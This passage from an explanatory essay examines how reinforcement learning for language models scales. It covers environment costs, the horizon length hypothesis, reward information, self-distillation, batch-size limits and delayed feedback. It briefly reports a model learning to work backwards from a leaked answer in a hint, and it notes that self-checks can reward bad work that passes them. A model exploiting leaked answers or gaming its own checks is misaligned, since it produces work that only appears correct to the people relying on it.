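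Two of the inputs are questionable. The 500,000 tokens were a projection for the following year, up from about 100,000 at the time. The 64 attempts are supposed to match DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16. With 16 attempts, the computation would cost $120 per run, or $600 for five runs.

Ryan Greenblatt did his own calculation in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* and thought Mechanize had overstated average spending per environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

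| | Mechanize | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $7.50 | $0.10 to $1 |
| Attempts per task | 320 over five runs | 100 to 1,000 |
| Computation per task | $2,400 | $10 to $1,000 |

Mechanize and Greenblatt roughly agree on the number of attempts, so their estimates differ mainly because of the price they assign to each one. Mechanize uses the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, reasoning that a company could otherwise sell the same computing time. Greenblatt points out that such prices may be three times what the computation costs the company, and he expects many training tasks to be smaller than Mechanize assumes. He also thinks spending on environments will stay around a tenth of spending on RL computation, because companies can buy chips more easily than they can organise thousands of people to write good tasks.

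Greenblatt supposes that a leading company might spend 5% of its budget on environments, which could come to $1 billion. That would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000.

The two sides also disagree about what better environments would achieve. Barnett and colleagues expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce a jump like the one GPT-3 brought to language models, if the practice generalises. Greenblatt replies that companies have been improving their environments all along, and that those improvements already account for much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He thinks further improvements will help keep progress on its existing trend but probably won't push it above that trend.

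AI systems could also make environments cheaper by building them. Greenblatt expected this help to grow gradually. *Frontis-MA1* describes a largely automated process that assembled 5,758 tasks, mostly from Kaggle, a website that hosts data sets and machine-learning competitions. For the competition tasks, people had already written the problem and chosen how to score it, so the process shows that software can cheaply convert existing problems, which is easier than inventing new ones. Even if each task would take a person 40 hours, the collection would hold only 26 years of task-time.

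The 10,000 years contain 87.6 million hours, so a budget of $1 billion allows $11.40 for each hour of human work a task represents. At that rate, a five-minute problem could cost 95 cents and an eight-hour task $91. A task costing $2,400 would have to represent about 210 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing piece of software from a detailed specification and a program checks that the copy behaves like the original. Some of these projects would be comparable to months of human work. But long tasks make each round of improvement slow. If a model worked ten times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person 210 hours would take the model 21 hours, and only about 417 rounds would fit in a year.

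## How much is learned from each episode, and do longer tasks need more training?

Fewer rounds of training fit in a year when tasks are long. If a model also needs more episodes to learn a long task than a short one, long tasks slow its progress further. The largest uncertainty in one of the best-known forecasts of AI progress was how much more training long tasks need.

### The horizon length hypothesis

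Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform society (TAI stands for transformative AI). Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second (one second of activity at human speed). H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. Cotra uses an "effective" horizon, which also rises when feedback is rare or noisy. P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. K × P^α is the number of horizons the model must be trained on, with the constants K and α taken from studies of earlier models. Because H multiplies everything else, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much training.

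Cotra's central figures were about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. From these, her median estimate of the training compute needed ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones, a factor of 10⁷, which is roughly the number of seconds in a year. She considered any horizon from one subjective second to several years plausible.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies AI trends, uses two tasks to show how much horizon lengths vary. A person balancing a pole on one hand sees the effect of each movement in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision worked. The company's horizon could therefore be up to 100 million times as long, and a model of the same size would need proportionally more computation to learn to run it.

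Cotra thought short horizons would be enough for a lot of valuable work. For example, a customer service call lasts a few minutes, but a model can learn to write sensible English from feedback on each word, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. She took long horizons seriously because natural selection may have produced some human abilities by testing them over whole generations, and an AI system might need similarly slow feedback to acquire them.

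Cotra's long-horizon case also depended on speed. A model working at human speed would run its network between 0.1 and 10 times a second. She expected long-horizon training to require running the network thousands of times a second, because otherwise it would take too many years. That is possible in simulation, but running the network faster doesn't make a real company's customers decide any sooner.

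Her forecast put the median date at 2050, which most forecasters now consider too late. The horizon multiplier isn't necessarily to blame, because she also underestimated how fast the computation available for training would grow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

### Testing the multiplier

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained models of many sizes on simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used MNIST to vary only the horizon.

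At each step, the model labelled one digit and scored 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong. A label affected only its own score, but the researchers lengthened the horizon artificially by making the algorithm give each label credit for later scores as well. With a horizon h of 1, a label received credit only for its own score. With a horizon of 256, it also received credit or blame for many later scores that it hadn't affected. This added noise to every update, so the model needed more data to average it out.

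The amount of data needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line:

episodes needed = a + b × h

Here a is the practice that the task requires at any horizon, and b is the extra practice for each unit of horizon. Both depend on the size of the model and the target accuracy. Cotra's formula has no fixed part a, so it overstates the cost of a longer horizon wherever a is large. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 100 times b:

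| Horizon | Training needed if proportional to h | Training needed with the fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

In this example, increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 requires almost no extra training, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 requires about nine times as much training. Hilton and colleagues could not say whether realistic tasks are long enough for the fixed part to stop mattering. Their line also fitted less well for short horizons and large models.

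The amount of training varied much more between tasks. A model learning Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a same-sized model learning digits with a horizon of 1. Longer delays between actions and rewards could explain part of the difference, but the game is also harder in many other ways.

The digit experiment leaves out a problem that most long tasks have. A model that guesses at random still labels one digit in ten correctly, so it has successes to learn from right away. A model attempting a long project may go thousands of attempts without a success.

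### When every step has to be right

If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^n, assuming that errors are independent and it can't correct them.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of task length on language models. They built tasks that used the same rules and the same kind of reasoning but needed different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. According to LabIndex's summary of the study, most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

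Longer sequences alone made training unstable, and performance sometimes collapsed. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because the model rarely finds a complete solution by chance and because the algorithm can't identify which action caused a failure. If the mistake comes at step 50, an ordinary RL algorithm discourages all 50 actions, even though the first 49 may have been correct.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports a similar loss of signal. As the shortest possible Sudoku solution went from 5 moves to 10 and then 15, average rewards fell and RL had smaller differences between rewards to learn from.

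*h1* (2025) analyses the same problem mathematically. Under its simplifying assumptions, training directly on long tasks with a reward only at the end requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time needs an average of about three attempts to complete a 10-step task once, 194 for 50 steps and almost 38,000 for 100 steps.

The straight line from the digit experiment measures how much noise a longer horizon adds when the model keeps receiving scores, while this exponential curve applies when the model gets no reward until everything works. In the second case, even Cotra's proportional multiplier could be far too low.

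Training need not grow exponentially with task length if the model can start with shorter tasks. In the *h1* analysis, gradually lengthening the tasks works as well as rewarding every step. Raising accuracy on short tasks from 90% to 99% would cut the average number of attempts needed to complete a 100-step task once from almost 38,000 to fewer than three.

Kim and colleagues shortened the effective horizon in two ways:

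- **Bundled actions.** The model fills several cells in one turn, so a puzzle with 45 empty cells might take 15 decisions instead of 45. This leaves fewer decisions to share the credit or blame.
- **Subgoals.** The model gets a reward for completing part of the puzzle, such as one 3 × 3 block. If the block has five empty cells and the model is 95% accurate, it succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 10% for all 45 cells.

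Both changes made training more stable and improved performance. The official summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports gains on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. If filling three cells together were just as error-prone as filling them one at a time, the chance of getting all 45 right would stay the same, and bundling wouldn't raise the success rate. Some of the benefit must therefore come from clearer credit for each action or from avoiding errors that extra turns introduce.

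Subgoals are easy to define in Sudoku because each block has a correct answer. A company developing a product can check whether the prototype works, but a working prototype may still have no buyers. Subgoals help with slow real-world tasks only when success at the intermediate steps predicts success at the end.

### Practising on short tasks

A developer may not need to train a model on long tasks if skill on short ones carries over. Epoch makes this objection to the horizon length hypothesis. Someone learning to run a company gets much of their feedback from conversations, sales and weekly results, long before the company succeeds or fails. Language models also do most of their learning by predicting the next token, which has a horizon of one token. If a model could train mostly this way and need only a little practice on long tasks, multiplying the whole training run by the longest horizon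 would greatly overestimate the training required. Epoch concludes that forecasters can't use the hypothesis to produce reliable numbers, though it calls this conclusion weak.

The Sudoku experiments support this objection. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary of the study by Kim and colleagues, reports that models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. Training had made each step more accurate, and longer puzzles require accurate steps. The models had more trouble with puzzles that needed a solving technique they hadn't practised.

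*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much weaker carry-over to longer tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate correct actions in four-step workflows until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. When every earlier step was correct, it got steps after the fourth right 68.8% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% of the time in the 16-step tasks. At 68.8% per step, it would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed.

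A late move in Sudoku follows the same rules as an early one, with fewer cells left to fill. In the workflows, the model had to keep track of more and more earlier results, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this from the effect of the number of steps. Practice on short tasks seems most useful when a long task mainly repeats the same kind of step. Real projects often create new problems late on, such as two components that work separately but not together.

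Developers can also lengthen practice gradually instead of choosing between short and full-length practice. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learned from long recorded attempts, split into pieces, and then did RL with progressively longer time limits. The agent outperformed strong baselines on very long tasks.

### What task-length measurements leave out

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a doubling of this length about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to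 20%.

On this measure, GPT-4 scored 3.5 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, which is at least 270 times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's "time horizon" measures how demanding a task is for a person, while the horizon length in Cotra's formula measures how long the learner waits for useful feedback. A programming job that takes a person 16 hours might have automatic tests that judge the result in minutes. The number of steps is a third quantity, and a long run may simply contain a lot of mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into one with 80.

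These measurements also don't cover how developers trained the models. A model might manage a 16-hour task because it practised on tasks of that length, or because practice on shorter tasks made each of its steps more reliable. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, leading RL developers were training models on longer and longer tasks in 2025, so practice on long tasks may account for some of the progress. To test the horizon length hypothesis, researchers would need to know how long the training tasks were and how much computation went into them, but AI companies rarely publish either.

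### The information in a pass-or-fail score

A model can spend hours on a task and receive only a pass or a fail. Information theory limits how much it can learn from that score. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in each score is:

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

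At a 50% success rate, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum. At 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits because it is unlikely, but a failure carries only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, has a similar weakness, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. The last column shows how often that would happen with 16 independent attempts.

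| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit | Groups of 16 with identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 | 98% |

A model that succeeds 99% of the time can learn at most 0.08 bits from each episode, the same as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Turning a fairly reliable system into a very reliable one therefore takes many episodes.

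Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much a model learns from an episode with how much it learns in pre-training. Each token of text gives the model up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about three bits later. A reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit when the model finishes, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the hardest tasks a model could do in 2025 took about a million output tokens, which works out to at most a millionth of a bit per token.

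The Dwarkesh Podcast separates the two causes with a formula:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A model learns less per token when tasks are longer and when success is rarer. Suppose it moves from 10,000-token problems that it solves half the time to million-token projects that it completes 1% of the time. The extra length cuts the information per token by a factor of 100, and the lower success rate cuts it by another factor of 12, for a total reduction of about 1,200 times.

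Developers can recover the second loss by choosing tasks that the model completes about half the time. As the model improves, they need harder tasks to keep its success rate near that level. A simulated environment can provide them, but a company that learns from real work has to take the jobs its customers bring.

Ord cautions that one bit is the maximum, and that a model may learn less from RL or pre-training than the theory allows. He adds that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked nearly always helps, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment, which rarely does.

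DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, made 5.3 million attempts during RL. If each had received a pass-or-fail score carrying the maximum one bit, the scores would have contained 0.67 megabytes of information. Yet the model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose about fivefold. Presumably, pre-training had taught it most of the mathematics, and RL taught it to use that knowledge more reliably. Learning a skill that is missing from the pre-training data might take far more information.

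Some evidence suggests that returns from RL are low in practice too. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to show that matching the gain from letting a reasoning model use 100 times as much computation per answer typically took 10,000 times as much RL computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL are thin. The information limit alone also wouldn't explain Ord's result. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pre-training, it would start at a disadvantage, but each further tenfold increase in computation could still bring just as large an improvement.

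### Feedback that contains more than a score

A score with partial credit can carry more than one bit. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. A written correction can carry more. If each token carries about three bits, as Ord estimates for pre-training, a 30-token correction contains about 90 bits.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Cursor used written feedback to train Composer 2.5, a later version of its coding agent. When the model tried to use a tool incorrectly, Cursor inserted text that suggested better tools, then used the corrected output to teach the model. This corrects the mistake itself and leaves the rest of the attempt alone.

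Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, so it's unclear from this result how much the written feedback contributed.

Self-distillation extends this idea to every token. Ronak Malde, the founder of a start-up called Trajectory, explained it in a talk that AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) summarises:

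1. The model attempts a task without help.
2. A second copy of the same model receives a hint, such as a correction or part of the solution.
3. The copy reads the first attempt and calculates which tokens it would have preferred at each point.
4. Training moves the original model towards those preferences, so that next time it can do without the hint.

In mathematical terms, training reduces the average over all positions of:

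−Σ q(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The copy with the hint gives v probability q(v), and the original model gives it probability p(v). One attempt therefore produces thousands of detailed targets. A reader points out in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that AlphaGo learned in a comparable way. Its network learned to imitate a stronger version of itself that had more time to search, which gave it hundreds of bits per attempt.

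Self-distillation could matter more for learning from deployment than for learning in simulation, because it works with a single attempt at a task. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and a real customer usually provides only one. But the training targets in self-distillation come entirely from the model's existing knowledge and the hint, so the hint is the only source of new information about the outside world. If the useful hint is that customers cancelled their subscriptions after three months, it still takes three months to get it.

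Training can also become unstable on long tasks. Malde reported this with models of around 120 billion parameters on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. Late in an attempt, the original model had often strayed far from what the copy would have done. The copy kept favoring a change of course, and the model learned to produce words like "wait" and "but" instead of making progress. Trajectory responded by adjusting the weight of each step according to how far the two had diverged.

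A hint can also reveal too much. In one of Malde's examples, the copy's hint included the answer to a problem, 000, and the model learned to work backwards from an answer it wouldn't normally have. Trajectory now uses another language model to rewrite hints, so that "The login token has expired", for instance, becomes advice to check the logs.

Malde says that with these changes, a 120-billion-parameter model outperformed ordinary RL on Mercor's office-work tasks, many of which need more than 100 tool calls. He gave no scores and few details of the comparison, and his company sells this kind of training. The company still runs updates in offline batches, so self-distillation has so far made each episode more informative but has not made updates immediate.

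### How far AI learners are from human ones

People often improve at a job after a few attempts. In the essay that Ryan Greenblatt was answering, Dwarkesh Patel compares AI training to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student. He thinks that RL isn't deliberate and adaptive in the way human practice is, and that it would be impractical to build a special training environment for every small part of a job.

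In a reply posted below the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Greenblatt suggests that people may learn at work through something very like RL. They find out from a colleague, or by looking at the result themselves, that something went well or badly, and they adjust. He thinks AI systems can do the same but are worse at checking their own work and at learning a lot from each update. He calls these differences quantitative and says that AI systems are improving at both.

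Self-checking can ruin the feedback even when the check is usually right. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which ten are good. Its check approves nine of the good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones. The check is right 90% of the time, but half of the work it approves is bad. Training on approved work then also rewards bad work that passes the check, which makes the problem worse. Greenblatt therefore asks for self-checking that stays accurate as the model learns to pass it.

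Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match a very large model after five billion interactions with the game, which makes the person 100 to 1,000 times as sample-efficient. For the Procgen game StarPilot, the factor was about 10,000. These models were trained from scratch, while the people could already recognise objects and had some idea of how games work. Hilton and colleagues expect a smaller gap for pre-trained models, so the figures probably overstate the disadvantage of today's language models.

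Greenblatt expects developers to get around poor sample efficiency before they eliminate it. They can build many environments, spend more computation on each piece of scarce feedback, and teach a skill once before copying it to every user's model. He also considers a hypothetical AI system that learns as efficiently as a person given the same computation. He estimates that a human lifetime uses about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning, so such a system would quickly become far more capable than any person. Some forecasters expect researchers to find an algorithm that efficient, but Greenblatt thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before they match the best human learners.

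Even if models differ from people only in how much experience they need, that difference can decide whether learning from deployment or learning in simulation is practical. If a person learns a job from 50 completed projects and a model needs 100 times as many, the model needs 5,000. A developer with a good simulator could produce that many in days, but few companies carry out 5,000 real projects of the same kind.

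## Can running many copies replace waiting for results?

A developer that needs results from 5,000 similar projects could learn from copies of its model working in thousands of companies at once. If 10,000 copies work continuously at human speed, they gather 10,000 years of experience in one year. That is as much task-time as Barnett and colleagues expect in the largest simulated training runs. Some forecasters think merging so much experience into one model could make it superintelligent.

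Adding copies increases the experience, but it doesn't bring the results any sooner. Suppose every result takes 90 days, and the developer updates the model after each round of results:

| Copies | Calendar time | Total experience | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | about 40,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 10,000 years | 4 |
| 40,600 | 90 days | 10,000 years | 1 |

A single copy could correct its approach more than 40,000 times, while 40,600 copies would make every attempt before seeing any results. How much this difference matters depends on how well a model can learn from a lot of data in a few rounds.

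### The limit on parallel data

An RL algorithm uses each attempt to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the score most. One attempt gives a noisy estimate because luck affects the score, but averaging over many attempts removes most of the noise. Once the average is close to the true gradient, more attempts hardly change it, and the weights can still move only a limited distance before the best direction changes.

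McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this as a formula. With a batch of B examples, one update achieves:

improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ B)

B_noise measures the size of the noise in a single example relative to the gradient. A batch of B_noise examples gets half of the largest possible improvement, and a batch ten times as large gets 91%.

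Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given level of performance:

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates the model would need with unlimited data per update, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with unlimited updates. If a developer uses 11 times the minimum data, the second bracket equals 10, so the first must equal 0.1, and the model still needs 1.1 times the minimum number of updates.

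| Data, compared with the minimum | Updates, compared with the minimum | Batch size, compared with the critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 100 |

The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min, the minimum amount of data divided by the minimum number of updates. Above that size, extra data soon saves few updates. Going from 11 to 101 times the minimum data reduces the number of updates by only 8%. If a task requires at least 100 updates and each must wait 90 days for new results, training would take almost 25 years even with unlimited copies.

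McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for five-a-side Dota 2. They expected long tasks and rare rewards to produce noisier gradients, so slow real-world work may be able to use more copies than short exercises can. The critical batch size also typically grew at least tenfold during training, which makes extra copies more useful later on. But neither effect lowers S_min, the minimum number of update steps needed.

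The derivation covers only the next update and assumes a well-chosen step size. The formula still fitted most of the training runs, including those on Atari games, though some of the game results were noisy. The formula may not apply to every kind of RL. For algorithms that learn to predict the future score of each action, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports little correlation between the critical batch size and the batch size that worked best.

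### Measurements on language models

Recent experiments on language models show similar limits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, making one update per batch. Between 512 and 8,192 responses per batch, progress depended almost entirely on the total number of responses, so making batches 16 times larger cut the number of updates needed for the same progress to about a sixteenth. Batches of 16,384 and 32,768 no longer followed this pattern.

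The Tencent researchers had to increase the learning rate along with the batch size. When they doubled the batch size without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score, so the number of updates fell by only about a sixth instead of half.

Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, made eight updates from each batch, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared batches of 512 and 4,096 responses:

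| Learning rate | Extra responses needed with the larger batch | Reduction in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40% | 5.7 times |
| Ten times higher | 134% | 3.4 times |

Running eight times as many attempts in parallel cut the number of rounds by much less than a factor of eight. The estimated critical batch size fell from about 9,000 responses to 2,000 as the learning rate rose. The researchers set the learning rate by a simple rule instead of tuning it for each batch size, and their measurements of gradient noise suggest that better tuning could make larger batches useful.

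*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains that level off at a similar batch size. The detection score was 0.18 with batches of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096.

If 10,000 copies each finish one task per round, they produce more attempts than most of these models could use efficiently in one update. This limit may be higher for harder tasks, but the experiments give little reason to expect a million copies to learn 100 times as fast as 10,000.

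More copies also can't remove an error that they all share. Some RL algorithms use a critic, a second model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a critic can reduce noise, but an imperfect one can push updates in the wrong direction, and larger batches can't correct that.

### When a few rounds are enough

A gradient update changes a model only slightly. In simpler problems, a learner can draw a firm conclusion from each batch and needs far fewer rounds. Suppose doctors have two treatments and T patients. Their regret is the total benefit lost by not giving everyone the better treatment. If they see each result before treating the next patient, the best strategy keeps worst-case regret roughly proportional to √T.

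Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, showed how close doctors can get if they see results only between batches. Their strategy splits patients equally between the treatments, checks after each batch whether one is clearly better, and uses only that treatment from then on. If there is still no clear winner before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average. With M batches, the worst-case regret is roughly:

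T^(1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

For a billion patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 139,000 |
| 4 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 44,000 |
| One per patient | 32,000 |

Two batches already do well because doctors can detect very small differences after a large first batch. After a million patients, they can detect a difference in average benefit on the order of a thousandth. If they miss a smaller difference, the remaining patients lose at most about a million units of benefit in total. The number of batches needed to bring the total loss close to √T grows as log log T, which is about five for a billion patients.

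The theorem assumes that results are independent, average benefits are fixed, extreme outcomes are rare, and doctors choose the batch sizes in advance. It also concerns the worst case. When one treatment is much better, doctors who see every result can do far better than √T. Matching them takes on the order of log T batches, or roughly 20 for a billion patients.

Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how much faster k copies can find a good option from a longer list. If the copies share results only once, they can be about √k times as fast as a single learner, and the researchers proved that no method can do better in general. For 10,000 copies, that is a speed-up of 100. Sharing results R times gives a speed-up of about ε^(2/R) × k, where ε is how far the chosen option may fall short of the best. With 10,000 copies and ε = 0.01:

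| Rounds of sharing | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 4,000 |

After each round, the copies drop the clearly worse options and divide their next attempts among the rest. The calculation again ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes independent rewards between 0 and 1 with fixed averages. The single-round result also assumes that each copy sees its own rewards immediately, so it would be too optimistic for a task whose rewards are unknown for 90 days.

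Some problems need many more rounds. Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that may have sharp edges. An algorithm that tests a very large number of points in each round does no better than one that tests a single point per round unless it has about n^(1/3) rounds, where n is the number of dimensions. That is 100 rounds for a million dimensions and 1,000 for a billion. The theorem describes the hardest functions of this kind, and training a neural network is a different problem, so these figures don't predict how long a training run takes.

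### Decisions made before the results arrive

Copies keep making decisions while they wait for results. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that the harm from this delay depends on whether the world stays the same.

If outcomes are independent and follow a fixed pattern, the delay adds a loss roughly proportional to the largest number of results the learner is waiting for at any one time. If 10,000 copies each make one decision a day and every result takes 90 days, they make 900,000 decisions before the first results arrive. That is about 2.5% of the decisions they make over ten years, and the share keeps shrinking, so the early losses matter less the longer the copies run.

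The cost can be much higher if outcomes follow no fixed pattern, as when a competitor changes its strategy. If f(n) is a bound on the regret over n decisions without delay, and G is the expected maximum number of pending results, the bound with delay becomes:

(G + 1) × f(n ÷ (G + 1))

If f(n) = √n, the bound on regret for the 3.65 million decisions these copies make in a year is about 1.8 million, or half a unit per decision. A single copy that made four decisions and saw each result before the next would have the same bound per decision, so by this measure the other 9,999 copies add almost nothing.

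This is an upper bound, and it requires delays that don't depend on the learner's choices. Joulani and colleagues don't know whether it is the best possible bound when learners see only the results of their own choices. It also compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, so a learner that has to keep changing strategy faces an even harder problem.

### Tasks that happen in stages

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, tested whether a more complicated skill can be learned in a few rounds. They trained simulated walking and hopping robots with a method called BREMEN, which repeats these steps:

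1. The current policy controls the robot for 100,000 or 200,000 time steps.
2. Several neural networks learn from all the stored data to predict how the robot will move.
3. A new policy learns to imitate the latest data and then practises on the networks' predictions, changing only a little at a time.
4. The new policy takes control of the robot.

BREMEN learned successful policies in five to ten deployments. SAC, a standard algorithm that changes its policy after every time step, needed at least 100,000, although it learned more from the same amount of data. BREMEN needed so few because it did most of its training in a simulation built from real data. The researchers assumed that the formula for scoring the robot was already known, which is rarely true of a business project.

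A few deployments won't always be enough, however much data each provides. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks with H steps in which d features determine the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state. If each deployment produces N attempts, the hardest tasks require at least about:

H ÷ log_d(NH)

deployments. With 100 steps, ten features and a million attempts per deployment, the formula gives 12.5, ignoring constants. Using 10,000 times as many copies lowers this only to 8.3.

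This happens because no copy can learn about a late stage until some copies reach it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, leaving too little data to improve the second stage. Adding patients at the first stage doesn't solve the problem if nearly all of them drop out.

The limit assumes that N grows no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as H and d. With exponentially more data, one deployment could try essentially every strategy. The limit can also disappear if attempts can start from any stage. A simulator can often start partway through by loading a saved state, but a developer can't start a real company in its third year to see how the model would run it.

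### Many updates from one batch

Training that needs many updates doesn't necessarily need many rounds. A developer can collect one big batch of results, store it and use different parts of it for many weight updates, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The drawback is that the later updates use off-policy data.

Algorithms can partly correct for this with a ratio:

ρ = probability of a token under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

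A ratio of 1 means both versions are equally likely to choose the token. These ratios multiply over a long attempt, so if the current model is 1% less likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, it is only 0.00004 times as likely to write the whole sequence. The data then describes situations the current model would almost never get into.

A common safeguard called clipping stops the model from learning from a token when ρ has moved too far from 1, but old data can still cause problems. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compares 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch in runs of 1,600 updates. Going from 4 to 16 updates per batch cut the number of batches from 400 to 100, but average accuracy fell with every algorithm tested. *BAPO* (2025) proposes a different way of clipping to prevent the training collapses that old data can cause.

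Models can learn from much older data with the right corrections. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained five language models on mathematics problems. Standard training collected new attempts 1,024 times and made four updates after each collection. Their method, μ-GRPO, collected attempts only four times and made 1,024 updates after each, for the same total of 4,096 updates. It matched or beat standard training on four of the five models.

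Simply reusing the data had not worked. With the usual clipping, training discarded more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off at a lower value. The model improved quickly when the clipping was much looser, but then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to badly scored responses. After training had made the beginning of such a response very unlikely, it kept adjusting the model on the rest. They prevented the collapse by ignoring a badly scored response as soon as any of its tokens became extremely unlikely.

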